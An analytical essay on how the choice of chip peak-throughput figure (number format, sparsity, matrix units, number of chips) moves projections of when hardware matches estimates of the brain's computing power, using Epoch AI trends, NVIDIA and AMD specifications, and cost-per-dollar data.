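Peak throughput rises from one generation of chips to the next, so quoting a higher figure for the same chip makes hardware appear to reach an estimate of the brain's computing power earlier. How much earlier depends on the growth rate. Epoch AI finds that the 16-bit performance of machine-learning chips has grown by 36% a year, doubling every 2.3 years, and that 32-bit performance has followed a similar trend.

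### Turning a ratio into years

Suppose a chip's peak today is P, and the peak of new chips doubles every T years. After t years it is:

peak = P × 2^(t/T)

Setting this equal to a brain estimate B and solving for t gives the waiting time:

t = T × log2(B ÷ P)

If someone quotes a figure k times larger for today's chip, P becomes kP and the waiting time gets shorter by:

shift = T × log2(k)

The shift is the same number of years whether a brain needs 10^13 operations per second or 10^17, because the brain estimate cancels out of the calculation.

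| Change of figure | k | Years earlier, doubling every 2.3 years | Years earlier, doubling every 1.8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse instead of dense (H100) | 2 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Peak instead of 40% utilisation | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Matrix instead of vector units (H100, dense FP16) | 7.4 | 6.6 | 5.2 |
| Any tenfold change | 10 | 7.6 | 6.0 |
| Sparse FP8 instead of FP64 on matrix units (H100) | 59 | 13.5 | 10.6 |
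| Dense FP4 instead of dense FP64 (B300) | 10,800 | 30.8 | 24.1 |
| A server of 8 chips instead of one chip | 8 | 6.9 | 5.4 |
| A rack of 72 chips instead of one chip | 72 | 14.2 | 11.1 |

The last column is included because Epoch AI's rate covers many kinds of chip, including gaming cards, and the fastest data-centre chips have improved more quickly. NVIDIA's dense 16-bit peak rose from 125 TFLOPS on the V100 in 2017 to 4,000 TFLOPS on Rubin in 2026, which is five doublings in nine years, or one every 1.8 years.

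The two bottom rows concern the amount of hardware, not number formats. "Brain-equivalent hardware" usually means one chip, but nothing about the brain requires that, and allowing a rack moves the date about as far as the 59-fold change in the throughput figure does.

The rule assumes that k stays constant over time, but for FP64 it has changed. In 2022, a projection from the H100's 67 TFLOPS (FP64, matrix units) at 36% annual growth would have reached 10^15 FLOPS in about nine years, or 2031. NVIDIA then cut its native FP64 peak, and the same calculation from Rubin's 33 TFLOPS in 2026 gives late 2037. When formats grow at different rates, each one needs a separately calculated date.

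### The first chip past 10^15

Most of the dates in this table are Epoch AI's release dates, and the chips are the first in its data to pass 10^15 operations per second. Peaks are in TFLOPS, or TOPS for integer formats.

| Figure | First chip past 10^15 | Peak | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| INT4, dense | NVIDIA A100 | 1,248 | May 2020 |
| INT8, sparse | NVIDIA A100 | 1,248 | May 2020 |
| INT8, dense | Biren BR100, then NVIDIA H100 | about 2,000 each | August and September 2022 |
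| FP8, dense | NVIDIA H100 | 1,979 | September 2022 |
| 16-bit, sparse | NVIDIA H100 | 1,979 | September 2022 |
| 16-bit, dense | Biren BR100, then AMD MI300X | about 1,020 and 1,300 | August 2022 and December 2023 |
| TF32, dense | NVIDIA B200 | 1,125 | March 2024 |
| FP4, dense | NVIDIA B200 | 9,000 | March 2024 |
| FP32, native | none (AMD's MI455X is at 315) | – | – |
| FP64, native | none (AMD projects 288 for the MI430X in 2027) | – | – |

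The INT4 entry comes from slides presented at MLSys, a machine-learning systems conference. The slides list the A100's INT4 peak as 1,248 TOPS dense and 2,496 TOPS sparse. People rarely quote these figures, but by this measure the A100's dense peak exceeded 10^15 operations per second two years before the H100.

The 16-bit peak of the BR100, from the Chinese chip designer Biren, is close to the threshold. Epoch AI rounds it to 1 × 10^15, so the actual figure could be slightly lower. But the chip's TF32 peak is 5.1 × 10^14 and its INT8 peak is 2 × 10^15, so if the peak doubles each time the number format's length halves, the 16-bit figure is about 1.02 × 10^15. Leaving out the BR100 because it is little known would move the date to that of the MI300X, more than a year later.

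The H100, at 989 TFLOPS, misses the dense 16-bit threshold by 1%. By the formula, that shortfall should take about two weeks to close, but NVIDIA's next chip with a higher 16-bit peak, the B200, came two years later. In dense INT8, Alibaba's Hanguang 800 reached 8.2 × 10^14 in September 2019, 18% short of the threshold, and no chip in the data closed the gap until 2022. Peak throughput rises in steps as new chips come out, so the formula describes an average and can easily be off by a year or two for a particular threshold. It is partly luck that sparse INT8 and dense INT8 crossed 10^15 about 2.3 years apart, as the formula predicts for a factor of two.

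Announcement dates are another source of error. Epoch AI's table dates the B200 to March 2024, but its sales data show the first shipments in late 2024. The A100 started shipping in June 2020, a month after its listed release date. NVIDIA launched Rubin in January 2026, and *NVIDIA Rubin GPUs Bring 10x Increase in Agentic AI Performance Versus Blackwell* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that it became generally available in July.

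### What the chips of 2026 add

The newest chips don't fill either of the empty rows. Rubin's native FP32 peak is 130 TFLOPS and the AMD MI455X's is 315, so even the higher figure would have to triple. At 36% growth a year, that would take until about 2030. NVIDIA's emulated figures for Rubin, 400 TFLOPS in FP32 and 200 in FP64, also fall short.

NVIDIA has cut INT8 throughput enough to put its newest chips back below the brain-equivalent threshold. A specification table reproduced by Wccftech lists Rubin at 0.25 POPS, a quarter of the 1 POPS required, and NVIDIA has since left the INT8 row out of its product page. On a chart of dense INT8 throughput, NVIDIA's chips would reach the threshold in 2022 and fall back below it in 2025.

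NVIDIA announced Rubin HPC, a chip for scientific simulation, in November 2026. *At SC26, Nvidia debuts new Rubin HPC chip, scientific research libraries* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that it will ship in 2028 with more than 50,000 CUDA cores, NVIDIA's name for its vector units, compared with just over 28,000 on Rubin. At Rubin's FP32 rate per core, 50,000 cores would give about 230 TFLOPS. NVIDIA promises three times the performance of Blackwell without naming a format, in an announcement quoted in *NVIDIA Reveals Rubin HPC GPU With NVLink 7* (Lilly, 2026). FP32 fits well, since three times the B200's 75 TFLOPS is 225, close to the 230 estimated from the core count. If that reading is right, Rubin HPC will still be far short of 10^15 FLOP/s in FP32, and probably further short in native FP64.

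### The same exercise at 10^13 and 10^17

Accelerators passed the lower end of the brain range, 10^13 operations per second, long ago in every format. Google's first TPU reached 9.2 × 10^13 in INT8 in 2015, and NVIDIA's P100 passed 10^13 in both FP32 and FP16 in April 2016. FP64 followed in 2020 with the A100, whose matrix units peak at 19.5 TFLOPS in that format. The choice of format therefore moves the 10^13 date by only about five years.

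No single chip has reached 10^17 FLOP/s in any format. The closest is Rubin, whose sparse FP4 peak of 50 PFLOPS is half that. The dates below assume 36% annual growth from the fastest chip in each format as of July 2026.

| Figure | Fastest chip in July 2026 (PFLOPS) | Reaches 10^17 |
|---|---|---|
| FP4, sparse | Rubin, 50 | late 2028 |
| FP4, dense | MI455X, 40.3 | 2029 |
| FP8, dense | MI455X, 20.1 | about 2032 |
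| 16-bit, dense | MI455X, 5 | 2036 |
| FP32, native | MI455X, 0.315 | 2045 |

At 10^17, the dates for the different formats are 17 years apart, a much wider gap than at 10^13, because chipmakers have spent the past decade adding speed in short formats and comparatively little in long ones. These dates are extrapolations, and I would not put much weight on any one of them. The earliest, for sparse FP4, could come sooner than projected because NVIDIA's planned Rubin Ultra has four dies to Rubin's two. If each die is as fast as one of Rubin's, the package will reach 10^17 without any improvement in the silicon.

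Supercomputers have already passed 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of the brain range. Summit, for example, had a measured FP64 speed of 1.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s in 2020. The date at which hardware reaches the top of the range is therefore some years in the past if a whole supercomputer counts, but two decades away if it must be a single chip running in FP32.

### Trends that switch formats half way

All of these dates hold the format fixed. Many charts of AI hardware instead plot the best figure available for each chip, and the best figure changes its meaning as the line goes up. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, showed a well-known example at the Hot Chips conference. The chart in Dally (2023), in *Hardware for Deep Learning*, has a vertical axis labelled "Int 8 TOPS" and rises a thousandfold in ten years. Its points are:

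| Chip | Plotted value | What the value measures |
|---|---|---|
| K20X (2012) | 3.94 | FP32, vector units |
| M40 (2015) | 6.84 | FP32, vector units |
| P100 (2016) | 21.2 | FP16, vector units |
| V100 (2017) | 125 | FP16, matrix units, dense |
| Quadro RTX 8000 (2018) | 261 | INT8, matrix units, dense |
| A100 (2020) | 1,248 | INT8, matrix units, sparse |
| H100 (2022) | 4,000 | FP8, matrix units, sparse |

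Of the seven values, only the RTX 8000's and the two sparse 8-bit figures after it are INT8 or close in meaning to dense INT8. The chart is still a fair answer to Dally's question of how much faster a single chip had become at running neural networks. *Heeding Huang's Law*, NVIDIA's account of the talk, describes the result as a gain in AI inference.

A trend line that mixes precisions becomes misleading when someone uses its slope to predict when hardware will reach a fixed brain estimate. From the K20X to the H100, the mixed line doubles every year. In FP32 alone, the same two chips went from 3.94 to 67 TFLOPS, a factor of 17, which is a doubling every 2.4 years. Extrapolated from the K20X, the mixed trend reaches 10^15 operations per second in late 2020 and the FP32 trend in early 2032. Both extrapolations are correct, but the meaning of "operation" changes along the mixed trend.

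Epoch AI credits matrix units and shorter number formats with about half of the overall improvement in performance since their introduction. If that means half of the doublings, a trend that mixes formats should double about twice as fast as a single-format trend, or every 1.15 years instead of every 2.3. Dally's chart has a similar slope.

A single column of data can also mix vector and matrix figures. Epoch AI's list of FP16 peaks, which is separate from its matrix-unit series, gives the H100's vector figure, 1.3 × 10^14 FLOP/s, but the B200's matrix figure, 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. From those two entries, FP16 performance appears to have risen 17-fold in eighteen months. The rise is 2.3-fold when matrix figures are used for both chips.

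### Where the thousandfold came from

Dally divided the gain into four factors and updated them in a May 2026 lecture in Singapore, published as Dally (2026), *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*. The updated version starts with the same generation of chips and ends with Blackwell, whose sparse FP4 peak of 20 PFLOPS is 5,000 times the starting figure. Doublings are in brackets.

| Source of the gain | 2012 to H100 | 2012 to Blackwell |
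|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16× (4.0) | 32× (5.0) |
| Complex instructions | 12.5× (3.6) | about 13× (3.7) |
| Manufacturing process | 2.5× (1.3) | 3× (1.6) |
| Sparsity | 2× (1.0) | 2× (1.0) |
| Two dies in one package | – | 2× (1.0) |
| Total | 1,000× (10.0) | 5,000× (12.3) |

The 13 is what remains after dividing 5,000 by the other factors.

"Complex instructions" means matrix units and their simpler predecessors. Fetching and decoding an instruction takes about 30 picojoules on Dally's scale, however much arithmetic the instruction triggers. A 16-bit multiply-add does two operations and uses another 1.5 picojoules, so each operation takes nearly 16 picojoules in all. The V100's matrix instruction does 128 operations for 110 picojoules plus the same 30 for fetching and decoding, or 1.1 picojoules per operation. That is a 14-fold saving, close to Dally's factor.

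The 16 for number formats is also an energy figure, because a multiplication's energy, like a multiplier's area, grows with the square of the number of bits. In peak throughput, the change from 32 bits to 8 is worth only a factor of four on the H100. We can split up the thousandfold using peaks alone:

17 (growth in FP32) × 7.4 (matrix units) × 4 (32 bits to 8) × 2 (sparsity) ≈ 1,000

This version is more useful for adjusting the dates because it uses the same quantities as the specification sheets. Dally's version better explains why the gains were possible within a chip's power limit. Neither version divides the gains precisely among their causes. A 2.5-fold gain from the manufacturing process can't account for a 17-fold gain in FP32, and the rest presumably comes from factors Dally leaves out, such as bigger chips that draw more power.

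On either version, much of the gain came from changes that are hard to repeat. Instruction overhead is already down to about 11% of the energy of the arithmetic, according to Dally, so removing it entirely would save very little. Another change was the addition of a second die, of which Dally said "we kind of cheated a little bit". Formats have also shrunk from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more are possible before each number is a single bit. If each halving doubled the peak again, the two together would equal 4.6 years of growth at Epoch AI's rate. That estimate is generous, because going from NVFP4's 4.5 bits per number to 2.5 would reduce memory traffic by only a factor of 1.8, and the accuracy of 4-bit models is already in dispute.

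Dally has also suggested a logarithmic format that stores only an exponent, including a fractional part. With four bits, its worst rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for a floating-point format and 33% for integers. This would make 4-bit arithmetic more accurate but would not by itself raise the peak. He also wants to go beyond the 2:4 sparsity pattern. A report of the Hot Chips talk, reprinted by StatNano (2023), quotes him saying "We're not done with sparsity", with activations and sparser weights as the next targets. If that works, sparse peaks could rise further above dense ones, which would also widen the gap between the dates estimated from each.

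The mixed trend has not slowed so far. Rubin's sparse FP4 peak is 12.6 times the H100's sparse FP8 peak after a little under four years, or roughly one doubling a year. The gain in dense BF16 over the same period is fourfold. I expect the two rates to move closer together as chipmakers run out of shorter formats to adopt, but people could reasonably have predicted the same in 2022, before FP4.

Slower growth would make the choice of figure matter more. The manufacturing process alone contributed a factor of three in twelve years, or one doubling every 7.6 years. If that were the only source of improvement left, counting skipped zeros would move the date of brain-equivalent hardware by 7.6 years instead of 2.3.

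### Two scales that try to remove the format

Analysts who add up the computing power of different chips need a common unit. One is the H100-equivalent, a chip's dense 8-bit peak divided by the H100's 1,979 trillion operations per second. It fixes both the precision and the treatment of zeros, so it avoids most of the problems above. However, a chip's peaks in the 8-bit formats FP8 and INT8 can now differ greatly. Rubin is worth 8.8 H100-equivalents in FP8 but 0.13 in INT8.

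The other is Total Processing Performance, or TPP, which US export controls on AI chips also use. It multiplies peak operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so that a 16-bit operation counts as much as two 8-bit ones. For the H100's dense peaks, in TFLOPS times bits:

16-bit: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

8-bit: 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

The two are equal, so choosing between them no longer moves any date. The same calculation for other chips, again with dense peaks on matrix units:

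| Chip | TPP in 16 bits | TPP in 8 bits | TPP in 4 bits | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,990 | 4,990 | 4,990 | 0.3 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 15,800 | none | 1 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| B300 | 36,000 | 36,000 | 54,000 | 2.3 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 8.8 |

TPP was equal across formats through the B200 because peak throughput doubled whenever the bit length halved. This fails for the B300 and Rubin, which have extra circuits for the short formats. It also never held for vector units, where the H100's FP32 peak of 67 TFLOPS gives a TPP of only 2,140.

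Using TPP for brain comparisons means choosing a number format for the brain's operations instead of the chip's. An estimate of 10^15 operations per second has a TPP of 8,000 if each operation needs 8 bits, about half that of an H100, and 16,000 if each needs 16 bits, about the same as one H100. At 4 bits the TPP would be 4,000, or a quarter of an H100, but that figure is too low. The H100 has no 4-bit circuits, so it would have to run the work in 8 bits, using half its peak 8-bit throughput.

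### Growth in what a dollar buys

The date can also mean the year when enough computing becomes affordable. Using TPP, Epoch AI found in 2026 that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023, a doubling every 1.7 years. The 90% confidence interval is 36% to 66% a year, which corresponds to doubling times of 2.3 to 1.4 years. Epoch AI added up the TPP of all the chips sold in each quarter, divided by what buyers spent on them, and adjusted for inflation.

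The average rose from 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second per dollar in early 2023 to 1.4 × 10^12 at the end of 2025. At the 2025 average, 10^15 operations per second costs about $5,700 in chips if each operation has 8 bits, and $11,400 if it has 16. With T now 1.7 years, the shift formula implies that a buyer with a fixed budget waits 1.7 years longer for 16-bit operations than for 8-bit ones. These prices assume that the chips run at peak throughput, and they exclude servers and electricity.

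TPP removes less of the effect of number format from this trend than it seems to. The GB300 has the same 8-bit and 16-bit peaks as the GB200 and costs more, yet Epoch AI credits it with 32% more performance per dollar, which must come from its higher FP4 peak. If we divide that 1.5-fold advantage out of the GB300's score, the average for the last quarter of 2025 falls by about 18%, and brain-equivalent hardware at 8 bits costs nearly $7,000. Over longer periods, TPP does remove most of the effect. Epoch AI gives the GB300 about 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016, whereas counting plain operations, from FP16 to FP4, would give a gain of about 800-fold.

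Performance per dollar also grew unevenly. It rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over the market. Extrapolating from the trend up to mid-2024 puts affordable brain-scale hardware decades away, but extrapolating from only the following eighteen months puts it very close. Epoch AI also prices Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay to have them made, but NVIDIA's at what outside customers pay. Partly for that reason, Google's TPU v6e comes out at 3.6 × 10^12, two and a half times the average.

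### Compared with the uncertainty about the brain

Carlsmith's main range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, spans a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. That moves the date by about 31 years at Epoch AI's 2.3-year doubling time, or 24 years at the faster rate. Choosing between sensible figures for one chip moves it far less. On Rubin, the dense FP4 peak is 8.75 times the dense BF16 peak, a difference of 7.2 years at the 2.3-year doubling time. The only comparable shift in the first table comes from using the B300's FP64 figure, and nobody would run a neural network on it in FP64.

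Probabilities give another way to compare the two. If we take the ones Carlsmith gave for a model with a counterpart for every neuron and synapse, and spread each evenly over its range on a logarithmic scale, we can read off the chance that one H100 supplies enough operations for such a model:

| H100 figure | Chance that it is enough |
|---|---|
| FP64, matrix units | 27% |
| BF16, dense | 45% |
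| FP8, dense | 49% |
| FP8, sparse | 54% |

Going from BF16 to FP8, or from dense to sparse, changes the probability by four or five percentage points, and no one would claim to know it that precisely. Even the 59-fold change from FP64 to sparse FP8 only raises it from about one in four to about one in two.

The choice of figure matters far more when a comparison uses a single brain estimate, as most published comparisons do. If that estimate is 10^15, a single chip reached it in 2020 by the sparse INT8 figure and in 2022 by the dense INT8 figure, and will not reach it in FP32 until around 2030.
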